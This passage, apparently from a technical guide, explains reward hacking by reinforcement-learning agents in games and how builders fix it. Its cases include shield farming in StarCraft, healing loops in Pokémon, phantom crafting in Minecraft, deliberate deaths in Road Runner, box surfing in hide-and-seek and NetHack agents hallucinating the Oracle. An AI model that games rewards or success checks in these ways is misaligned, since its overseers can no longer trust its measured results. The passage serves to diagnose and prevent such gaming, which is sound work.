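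Suppose the last enemy has 100 health left and the agents have just broken its shield of 50. Killing it now earns 100 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, a total of 310. If the shield takes ten steps to recover and break again, waiting one cycle before killing the enemy is worth (50 + 310) × 0.99^10, or about 326. The agents face the same choice after every cycle, so they never finish the battle. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about 473.

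At γ = 0.99, the agent gains from the trick if a cycle takes at most 14 steps. At γ = 0.999, it gains from cycles of up to 149 steps, so a longer horizon again makes the problem worse.

To remove the incentive, a builder can use minus the enemy's remaining health and shield as the potential. Damage then earns the same as before, but regeneration costs the agents what they gained. Without discounting, the cycle looks like this:

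| Event | Reward for damage only | Regeneration charged back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents break the shield | +50 | +50 |
| The shield recovers | 0 | −50 |
| The agents break it again | +50 | +50 |
| The shield recovers again | 0 | −50 |
| Total | 100 | 0 |

Waiting now only delays the 210 points for the kill and the win, so the agents do best to finish the battle.

Because the potential is set to zero when an episode ends, the agents receive the same total reward for damage whether they win or lose. If the enemy team starts with 600 points of health and shield and wins with 120 left, the potential jumps from −120 to zero when the battle ends, and the losing agents receive 120 points. Together with the 480 they earned for damage, that makes 600, the same as for a victory. Rewarding damage this way can guide the agents towards winning, but it can't make a narrow defeat worth more than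 a heavy one. A builder who wants that preference has to include it in the main reward.

Dharna and colleagues say that a patch stopped the shield exploit, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what appears to be the same behaviour two years after SMAC came out. On one map, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. The Stalkers' best tactic is to shoot, retreat when the Zealots approach, and shoot again. The agents soon won almost every battle. Later in training, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The paper infers that they had learned to keep the enemy alive. Shooting and retreating may have led them to the exploit, since each retreat gives the Zealots' shields time to recover.

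The sparse reward would also have removed the incentive to farm shields, though it gives agents much less to learn from. Agents still cheated in experiments without reward shaping, by running out of the controllable area.

Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong goal, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is not what the builder wants. If OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score and added a potential for progress around the course, the agent might have discovered the finish line sooner. But circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing, so with enough training the agent would probably have gone back to circling.

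### Flowers and endless battles in Pokémon Red

Designers can easily subtract the reward for damage when the enemy recovers, but deciding what to subtract from a reward for exploration is harder. Exploration is most of the difficulty in Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks between towns, catches and trains creatures, and uses them to fight a series of gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats a gym leader.

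Peter Whidden, who made a 2023 video of an early Pokémon agent, told Dharna and colleagues that he first rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If no stored image was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the collection.

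At first this worked, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Different combinations of these moving elements kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by walking to the next town. Ten independent elements with four positions each, for example, can produce more than a million different screens.

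Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, so a screen had to differ more from earlier ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The fix works because walking somewhere new changes much more of the picture than a moving flower does. Too high a threshold could leave small but important changes unrewarded, such as a new item in a menu.

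Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent seeking novelty could get stuck in front of a screen of random static. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap depended on the agent's observations as well as its reward. An agent that was told only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour, would not have found them endlessly new, but it might have found some other source of novelty in what it was told.

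A later team that included Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching new locations instead of seeing new screen images. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) gave the agent 0.005 points for each map coordinate it visited for the first time in an episode. The agent therefore earned no exploration reward for watching animated flowers, or for walking in circles after the first lap.

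They also gave 2 points for each completed event, such as a trainer battle or a step in the story. A third reward was for healing, and restoring a creature from almost no health to full health earned about 2.5 points. The last reward was for the creatures' combined levels. Above a total of 22, it fell to a quarter of its normal rate, to discourage the agent from fighting weak wild creatures for experience.

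The agent normally began with Squirtle, a water creature with an advantage over Brock, the first gym leader. The researchers ran each version five times and measured how often the agent beat Brock and how often it reached Cerulean City, the site of the second gym.

| Version | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Coordinates visited | Heals per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rewards | 99% | 85% | 4,275 | 13 |
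| No exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 3,284 | 0 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 5,637 | 1 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 4,560 | 12 |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 95% | 0% | 2,283 | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 4,787 | 9 |

Without the exploration reward, the agent hardly left the start. With ten times the normal exploration reward, 40 new coordinates were worth as much as a completed event, instead of 400, and the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. It still visited fewer places than the normal agent, probably because Brock blocked its way. Completing events also extended the episode, so skipping them left it less time to walk.

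The healing reward had the same flaw as the StarCraft reward, since it added reward for regained health but subtracted none for lost health. An agent that began with the Pokémon Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed drained health from the Zubat, and the Zubat's Leech Life drained it back, so the battles went on almost endlessly and the agent kept earning healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and earned another there. In some runs with other settings, agents fought near their home town and returned to the player's mother to heal.

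Removing the healing reward stopped the Bulbasaur agent from farming health, and it then reached Cerulean City in 26% of episodes. But without the reward, agents stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which also act as restart points, so they had to walk back from the first town whenever all their creatures fainted. Squirtle agents beat the second gym leader in 7% of episodes without the healing reward and 27% with it, although results varied widely between runs.

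A potential that gives each creature 2.5 points multiplied by its fraction of full health would still reward healing immediately, but would subtract the same amount when the creature lost that health. This should remove the net reward from the Zubat battles, but Pleines and colleagues report results only for keeping or removing the healing reward.

Even a reward that the agent can collect only once can distort its choices. In one version the agent chose its starting creature, and it consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against Brock. Picking any of the three creatures completed an event worth 2 points, but Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur. At the team's discount factor of 0.997, getting those points one step earlier is worth 0.006 points. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, so the 2 points for defeating him are worth only about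 0.0002 when the agent chooses.

None of the versions reached the third gym. A small tree blocks the way, and the agent must obtain a special move, teach it to a suitable creature and use it in front of the tree. Pleines and colleagues think the agent needs another reward to learn this, but warn that each refinement could introduce new weaknesses.

Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that training remains brittle, and that agents often repeat actions, use menus pointlessly or wander aimlessly. They combine frequent rewards with several mechanisms to counter loops and button spam. Their goals are more modest: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass outside town and winning the first rival battle.

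### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues trained a network to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They rewarded the agent for each item it needed along the way, from logs and planks to iron tools. One problem with these rewards was that the agent could earn one for an item without having a usable copy of it.

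To keep the agent from collecting the same items endlessly for reward, the researchers worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe to estimate how many of each item a player would need. They gave no reward beyond that number, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. They also divided the reward for bulk items, so that 20 planks together earned 1 point, as much as a single crafting table. Otherwise the agent might have made planks but not the table.

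Dharna and colleagues describe a loophole that the caps did not close. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player never made it. This uses no materials and the item is useless, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table, it could not make the wooden pickaxe it needed to mine stone and make better tools. The cap may even have made the problem worse, since an agent that has already received its one reward for a table gets no more reward for making a real one.

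An agent that had first received extra training on videos of the opening minutes of play did not get stuck in the loophole. The researchers attribute this to the early-game model's stronger tendency to craft items properly. Before reinforcement learning, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the general model.

The shortcut stops being worthwhile once an agent often gets further. Both a phantom table and a real one earn 1 point, but only the real one lets the agent go on to earn about 20 points for other items before the first diamond. An agent that has never made a pickaxe has no experience of those 20 points, so at first the phantom table seems just as good and requires less.

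After reinforcement learning, the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made them 57% and 12% of the time, respectively.

Why the general model failed is less certain. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers blamed phantom crafting for the model's failure to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe. But according to the 2022 paper, the model learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, then failed to smelt iron. Mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe, so that agent must have made real tools. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

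The item rewards could also mislead an agent that crafted properly. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can earn points for stone most quickly by digging straight down, but this takes it away from the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

### Checking a reward before adding it

Before adding a reward, a builder can look for cycles by listing every way the rewarded quantity can fall and rise again. Shields and health recover, a player can drop an item and pick it up again, and a kart may be able to reverse over a checkpoint. If the rewards around a cycle add up to more than zero, the builder can use a potential to subtract reward for the losses, give the reward only once per episode, as with map coordinates, or cap the total reward, as with Minecraft items.

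Even if an agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop of actions, it may still be able to earn the reward without doing anything useful. The builder should look for the easiest way to trigger the reward, which for the item reward in Mario Kart is to throw every item away at once. Training an agent on the new reward alone, the test suggested earlier for survival bonuses and step penalties, would have exposed the problems with both the flowers and the phantom table. Sometimes the builder can move the reward to a later step that requires the first to have worked. For example, rewarding the wooden pickaxe instead of the crafting table removes the reward for a phantom table, but also makes the first success rarer.

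The builder should also check whether the agent can later do without the added reward, for example by reducing it to zero towards the end of training and watching a measure of the real goal, such as battles won. If that measure falls, the agent may have been pursuing the added reward instead of the goal, or it may have forgotten something that the reward had reinforced. Leaving a reward out from the start tests whether the agent needs it to learn. In Pokémon Red, agents reached about the same level without the level reward, but they needed the exploration reward to get started. This test didn't show whether they would still need the exploration reward after learning the route.

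Baker and colleagues used this kind of withdrawal in their Minecraft training. To stop the agent from forgetting what it had learned from the videos, they penalized it for acting differently from the original model, and they gradually lowered the penalty's weight from 0.2 to about 0.03 over about 4,000 rounds of training. Early on, the penalty preserved skills that had not yet earned any reward, and by the end the agent was much freer to pursue the item rewards. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only the four items the early-game model could already obtain.

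## Making the game harder as the agent improves

Extra rewards can guide an agent only through situations it reaches, and an agent that keeps dying in the first room gets no practice in the second. A builder can also change the tasks, starting with easy ones and making them harder as the agent improves. An order of tasks chosen to help learning is called a curriculum.

The levels of many games already form a curriculum. Using it takes no extra work, but the agent has to complete each level to reach the next, so one very hard level can keep it from reaching any later ones. Some Atari games also have difficulty settings and alternative modes, although the Farama Foundation lists only one difficulty and one mode for Road Runner.

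A builder can write a curriculum by hand, for example by starting some episodes later in the game, as Clark and colleagues did in both Mario games. The builder then has to guess what will be hard for the agent and when it will be ready to move on.

Another option is procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random number called a seed. It can supply any number of levels, but they don't get harder over time, and random levels may lack the structure that makes a task difficult. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues scattered blocks at random to make mazes, but the blocks rarely formed walls.

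### Replaying the most useful levels

A program can also choose levels by estimating how much the agent can still learn from each one. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a widely used method for doing this. It requires a way to load the same level again, but no information about the level's difficulty.

1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to use a new level or an old one. In the main experiments, the chance of an old level equals the share of the training levels that the agent has already played.
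2. If the level is to be new, the program picks any unplayed level with equal probability.
3. If it is to be old, the program picks level i with probability (1 − ρ)·P_score(i) + ρ·P_stale(i), which favours levels with high scores and levels the agent has not played for a long time.
4. The agent plays the level, and the learning algorithm uses the episode as usual.
5. The program gives the level a new score, records when the agent played it, and returns to the first step.

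The score measures how wrong the agent's value estimates were. For each step, the program compares the value the network predicted with a better estimate, which it calculates afterwards from the rewards that followed and the network's later predictions. The score is the average size of the difference.

Suppose a level gives 1 point for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the network has learned to predict p, its error is 1 − p after a success and p after a failure, which averages 2p(1 − p). This average is zero for levels the agent always fails or always solves and highest, at 0.5, for levels it solves half the time, so the program favours levels the agent can solve but not reliably.

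P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1 and β controls how strongly the program favours the top-ranked levels. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. Jiang and colleagues set both β and ρ to 0.1 for their main tests, which gives the second-ranked level only about a thousandth of the first one's weight in P_score. About 90% of replays therefore go to the level with the highest score, until the agent improves at it and another level takes its place. The staleness term matters because old scores were measured on an earlier version of the agent. The method improved results only when the program used both terms.

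Jiang and colleagues tested prioritized replay mainly on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game, then tested them on levels the agents had not seen. Prioritized replay raised the average normalized return on those levels by 28% over choosing training levels uniformly, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games.

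They also tested it on small grid worlds whose difficulty they could measure, for instance by counting rooms. The program had no access to these measurements but gradually moved to harder levels. In the most difficult set, this shift began after about 4,000 training updates. An agent with 6,000 levels to choose from then did better than one that sampled uniformly from about four billion.

### A second learner that designs levels

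Prioritized replay can only choose among levels that already exist. Dennis and colleagues trained a neural network to design new ones. The simplest reward for the network is the negative of the agent's reward. But a maze with no path to the goal then gives the network as much reward as any maze could, and the agent learns nothing from it.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second player. The protagonist is the agent the builder wants to train, and the antagonist plays the same levels. The designer's reward is the gap between their rewards:

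regret ≈ antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

Regret normally means the difference between the best possible reward and the reward an agent got. Nobody knows the best possible reward on a new level, so the antagonist's reward is used as an estimate. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase the difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 0.01 for each step taken, and failure earns nothing:

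| Maze | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Designer's reward in PAIRED | Designer's reward without an antagonist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both solve it in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Neither can solve it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 50 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

PAIRED rewards its maze designer for the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, so the designer gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve. It gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist solves that one fastest. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the designer has to make a harder one.

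In practice, both players try each level several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise. The designer can also earn a reward when the players are equally good. Suppose success earns 1 point and each player has four tries at a level, with a 50% chance of solving it each time. The antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the expected gap is about 0.44. The estimate therefore favours levels that the players solve only sometimes, much as prioritized replay does.

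Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on two difficult human-designed mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one in 40% of trials and the other in 18%. Agents trained against a designer with no antagonist solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 trials across five training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but random training clearly did worse than PAIRED.

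The designer adapts slowly because it has to learn too. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines PAIRED with *Prioritized Level Replay* so that the program can switch quickly between levels the designer has already made.

### When the designer appeared to take sides

PAIRED assumes that both players face the same level. In the mazes, the designer places every block before play begins, so it can't treat the players differently.

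The team also tried the method on a simulated robot, with the designer changing a joint's resistance while the robot moved, but training failed, according to Dharna and colleagues. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two players, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

If two equally skilled players each earn 60 points under the same forces, the regret is zero. But if the designer can apply different forces to each, raising the antagonist's score to 90 and lowering the protagonist's to 10, the regret is 80 even though the antagonist plays no better. The protagonist then gets an impossible task, which the regret formula was meant to prevent.

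The researchers never fully established how the designer distinguished between the players. The two policies may have begun to move the robot into different positions, so that its position revealed which player was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions the designer could recognize. Dharna and colleagues describe this as collusion, but neither network needed to plan it, since both received more reward whenever the gap widened.

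The 2020 paper reports a similar experiment that worked, in which the designer applied extra turning forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Once the researchers removed a limit on the strength of these forces, a designer without an antagonist drove the robot's reward to zero, whereas the PAIRED designer kept the task solvable. Dharna and colleagues do not explain what differed in the failed trial.

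If recognition was the cause, a builder could choose the sequence of forces before the episode and use it for both players. This would prevent the designer from responding to either player, but it would also rule out levels that react to what the player does.

### Curricula in 2025 and 2026

Prioritized replay is still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses it to select training levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) compares it and other standard methods with a new one, DiCode. One of those other methods, sampling for learnability, scores a level directly by p(1 − p), which is half the ideal error calculated above. A 2024 study by Rutherford and colleagues, cited by Mitsides and colleagues, found that two common scores, one of them based on value errors, correlate poorly with learnability in practice.

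Scoring by p(1 − p) also has a weakness. If a level's outcome depends on a coin toss, the agent's success rate stays near 50% however long it trains, so the level keeps a score near the maximum. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for such a level.

DiCode uses a language model, Qwen3-235B, to write new levels as Python code. The agent trains for Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting in a procedurally generated world with dungeon floors. DiCode starts from an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, provided that the agent solves every existing variant of that level less than a quarter of the time. Among the levels that qualify, it favours those with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates, then describes a new level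 and writes its code. A short test run then removes levels that crash.

One early level had workstations and extra resources near the agent so it could practise making iron armour. When the agent did well, the language model wrote a version without this help. The average success rate across the training levels stayed at about 50%.

| Training method | Average return in Craftax |
| --- | --- |
| DiCode | 48.6 |
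| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Language model may set only the goal | 42.8 |
| No curriculum | 41.6 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.1 |

DiCode agents defeated a gnome warrior, an enemy deep in the dungeon, in 15% of games, while agents trained with the older methods never did. Most of the gain came from letting the language model change the starting conditions and rules.

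None of the older curriculum methods beat training without a curriculum. They could choose only among Craftax's seeds, which change the terrain but not the order in which an agent has to acquire skills, so the seeds may have differed little in difficulty. Every method trained for two billion game steps, but this budget does not count the computing needed to run the language model.

### When harder levels pay less at first

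DiCode's levels have specific goals, such as defeating a particular enemy, but Craftax also gives frequent rewards for easy things like eating and collecting resources. Mitsides and colleagues found that without a reward for reaching the goal, agents collected the easy rewards and ignored the goal. As a result, the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent failed because it was pursuing other rewards.

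They added a bonus for reaching the goal, equal to at least twice the agent's current average return in the normal game. The size matters because reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose an agent can earn 20 points by ignoring the goal, or 10 points on the way to it plus a bonus of 40 if it succeeds. Pursuing the goal gives a higher expected return when the chance of success is above 25%. A fixed bonus would become less attractive as the agent got better at earning other rewards, so the program raises the bonus as the agent's average return rises.

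The same incentive exists whenever a game's later levels are harder. An unskilled agent may earn much less on Level 2 than on Level 1, even if a skilled one would earn more there. The NetHack programs that stayed on the upper floors faced a similar choice.

In Road Runner, this led to the deliberate deaths mentioned earlier. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that kills itself at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

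Saunders and colleagues trace the exploit to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). Its appendix lists Road Runner among eight Atari games with a "score exploit", meaning that an agent exploring by occasional random actions finds a way to maximize the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The paper does not describe the deaths. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically learn an exploit in Road Runner that differs greatly from human play and gives them superhuman scores. The exploit is therefore well documented, but the explanation of how it works comes from Saunders and colleagues.

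### When dying pays

Suppose a simplified Road Runner has three lives and no way to earn more. Level 1 takes 1,000 steps. An agent that dies just before the end goes back 600 steps and can earn 3,000 points by again eating ten piles of birdseed and luring the coyote under two trucks. On Level 2, the agent survives for 200 steps per life and earns 500 points.

An agent that reaches the end of Level 1 with all three lives can go on to Level 2 and earn 3 × 500 = 1,500 points. If it deliberately dies twice first, it earns 3,000 + 3,000 + 500 = 6,500. Each deliberate death trades a life on Level 2 for a repeat of Level 1, so dying raises the score as long as a life on Level 2 is worth less than 3,000 points.

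| Change | Go on to Level 2 | Die twice first | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,500 | 6,500 | Die |
| Penalty of 1,000 for each lost life | −1,500 | 3,500 | Die |
| Bonus of 5,000 for completing Level 1 | 6,500 | 11,500 | Die |
| Repeated stretch pays nothing | 1,500 | 500 | Go on |
| Life-loss termination | 500 | 0 | Go on |
| Agent learns to earn 4,000 per life on Level 2 | 12,000 | 10,000 | Go on |

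The penalty makes no difference because the agent eventually loses all three lives either way. The completion bonus doesn't help because the agent still completes Level 1 on its last life.

These figures leave out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's choice depends mostly on the next hundred steps or so, which are worth about 500 points on Level 1 and 250 on Level 2. Dying deliberately is still better, but a large enough penalty or bonus can now change that, because it brings the penalty forward and delays the bonus. A penalty above about 300 points would be enough, as would a bonus above about 250.

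Giving no reward for the repeated stretch removes the incentive to repeat it, with or without discounting. The builder could reward each pile of birdseed only once per game, as Pleines and colleagues did with map coordinates in Pokémon Red. Ending the episode when the agent loses a life also works, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

The last row shows why an agent can get stuck with this strategy. An agent that had mastered Level 2 would score more by going on, but one that dies twice gets little practice at it. It spends 200 of its 2,400 steps per game (8%) on Level 2, compared with 38% for an agent that goes straight on. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in. A person expects to improve on Level 2, but the agent's value estimates reflect how well it plays now.

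A builder can fix this problem by starting some training episodes on Level 2. The rewards stay the same, so at first the agent still scores more by dying, but it gets practice on a level it would otherwise avoid. Once a life on Level 2 is worth more than 3,000 points, the agent has a reason to go there by itself.

### Whether later levels damage earlier skills

One neural network usually plays every level, so a change that improves its play on Level 2 may make it worse on Level 1. This is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Researchers had mostly studied it in networks that learn several tasks, but *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it also happens within a single game.

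In one experiment, researchers trained an agent until its score stopped improving. They then copied its network and trained the copy only from the point where the original had got stuck, leaving the original unchanged. The copy could learn the later part of the game without damaging the skills needed to reach it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and traps, the original agent stopped at 6,600 points, while the second agent reached as many as 14,500. The original had already encountered later parts of the game, so a lack of exploration does not explain why it was stuck.

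The researchers repeated the experiment across the Atari games with Rainbow, an enhanced version of DQN. They started a second agent from the highest-scoring point in one of the original agent's runs. The second agent improved the score in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Training a single agent for twice as long gave a median gain of 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network as well gave 7.4%.

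These controls make interference a likely explanation, but the second agent also has an easier task. It starts every episode at a good position, which the original agent might reach only occasionally, and never has to play the earlier part of the game.

In a more direct test, researchers divided games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments worsened predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse. In Pong, training on one segment generally improved predictions for the rest, as it mostly did in Q*bert, except at the very beginning of the game.

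Fedus and colleagues measured prediction errors in this test, and a larger error doesn't always change which action the agent chooses. Still, the results are a reason for builders to be careful about moving an agent permanently to harder levels, especially if the game's levels look or work very differently.

Newer curricula commonly return to earlier levels. Prioritized replay does this through its staleness term, although Jiang and colleagues introduced that term to keep the scores up to date. DiCode also replays earlier levels, and it reserves 20% of the game steps in every update for the full version of Craftax, partly to stop the agent from adapting too closely to the artificial levels. Mitsides and colleagues did not test DiCode without these precautions, so it is unclear how much the agent would have forgotten.

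## Finding and fixing loopholes in the game software

An agent can also collect a sensible reward without meeting the challenge if the software has a loophole. The loophole may be in the game's physics, in the program that connects the game to the learner, or in the check for success. If the game is a neural network that imitates another game, the loophole may come from something the network failed to learn. Researchers can't tell from a rising reward curve alone whether the agent is learning the task or avoiding it.

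### Physics and boundaries

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object so that the other team can't move it. At each step the hiders get +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move, so the hiders have time to prepare, and neither team gets any reward.

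In early versions, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to win every time by grabbing a wall and running backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. OpenAI, in captions that Packt Hub repeats, describes the behaviour as rare and mentions a box instead of a wall. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside.

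A penalty of 10 works only if it applies at every step the agent spends outside. Staying hidden for the whole main phase earns 144 points before discounting, so a one-time penalty would hardly matter. Applied at every step, the penalty makes hiding outside worth −9 a step, which is worse than the −1 for standing in plain view.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building anything.

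Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the program applies the force that moves an agent whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it can drag the box along.

A developer could prevent this by applying the force only to agents on the floor. In the published experiment, the hiders instead learned to counter it by locking every box before building the shelter. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

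The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air. Both tricks depend on how the physics engine handles collisions. A developer can make the walls thicker, have the engine calculate motion in smaller steps, or put back any object that leaves the arena.

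Locking a ramp at the edge and pushing it through the wall both leave the seekers without a ramp, but the researchers wanted only the locking. A penalty for that outcome would have discouraged both, whereas fixing the collisions removes only the bug.

The reward was little help in noticing these behaviors, because a new skill doesn't necessarily change the balance between two competing teams. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Fort building clearly changed these measurements, but box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, so the surest way to recognize it was to watch the games.

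### Between the game and the learner

StarCraft agents exploited a gap in the software between the game and the learners by leaving the area they controlled, so that the game's built-in computer player would fight for them. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments without reward shaping, and the team thought training was going to plan. The team discovered the trick only when they looked at the battles.

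To win properly, the agents have to coordinate their movements and fire, whereas to leave, each only has to keep walking. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, a team that wins one battle in ten averages −0.8. The built-in player also commands the enemy, so in an even battle it should win about half the time for either side, and leaving should average about 0. Leaving is therefore the better choice until the team can win more than half its battles by itself, but a team that always leaves gets no practice at fighting.

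The researchers fixed the problem by changing the boundary. A penalty for leaving would have needed to exceed 1 point in this example to deter a team that never wins.

Any fallback in the connecting program can cause the same problem. Suppose the program restarts the game after a crash and reports the interrupted episode as a truncation. An agent that can crash the game just before losing would avoid the defeat.

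### The check for success

NetHack's score is a poor guide to progress, so researchers also set narrower tasks in the game. In one, the agent's only reward is 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a reward based on the judgement of a language model, Llama 2. The model read pairs of NetHack's in-game messages, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that suggested better progress. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices and combined it with the 50 points for the Oracle. Their agent succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues give 40%).

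The researchers inspected the agent's play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters appear as other creatures. Then it found another monster and stayed close without attacking. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the Oracle. The success check read the displayed character, so it recorded a win.

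An agent trained on the 50 points alone did not find this trick, probably because it was too weak a player. Suppose the trick takes four steps: surviving until a mold appears, killing it, eating it, and leaving the next monster alone. An agent that manages each step one time in 50 will complete all four once in 6.25 million games, while an agent that manages each step half the time will complete them once in 16.

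The language model's reward improved those odds. Agents trained on it killed more monsters and lived longer, and the messages it rewarded included offers to eat a corpse. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards produced the exploit only together. The added reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the points for the Oracle gave it a reason to use those skills on the mold.

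The result also depended partly on chance. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without much changing their meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A developer who tried only that wording could have concluded that the check was sound.

The team then closed the known loophole by making a version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Their method still solved this version, though less often. Reading the monster's true identity from the game's memory would be a more general fix, because it wouldn't depend on what the character sees. The phantom crafting tables in Minecraft need the same kind of fix.

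### Learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of a game to predict what happens after each action. An agent can then train on the predictions instead of the game, which often takes much less computation. But the predictions are never perfect, and the agent may learn to exploit the errors.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player's score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

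In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball started to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in Doom. The controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted its predictions.

The fix was to make the simulated game less predictable. The world model produces a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

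| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in Doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

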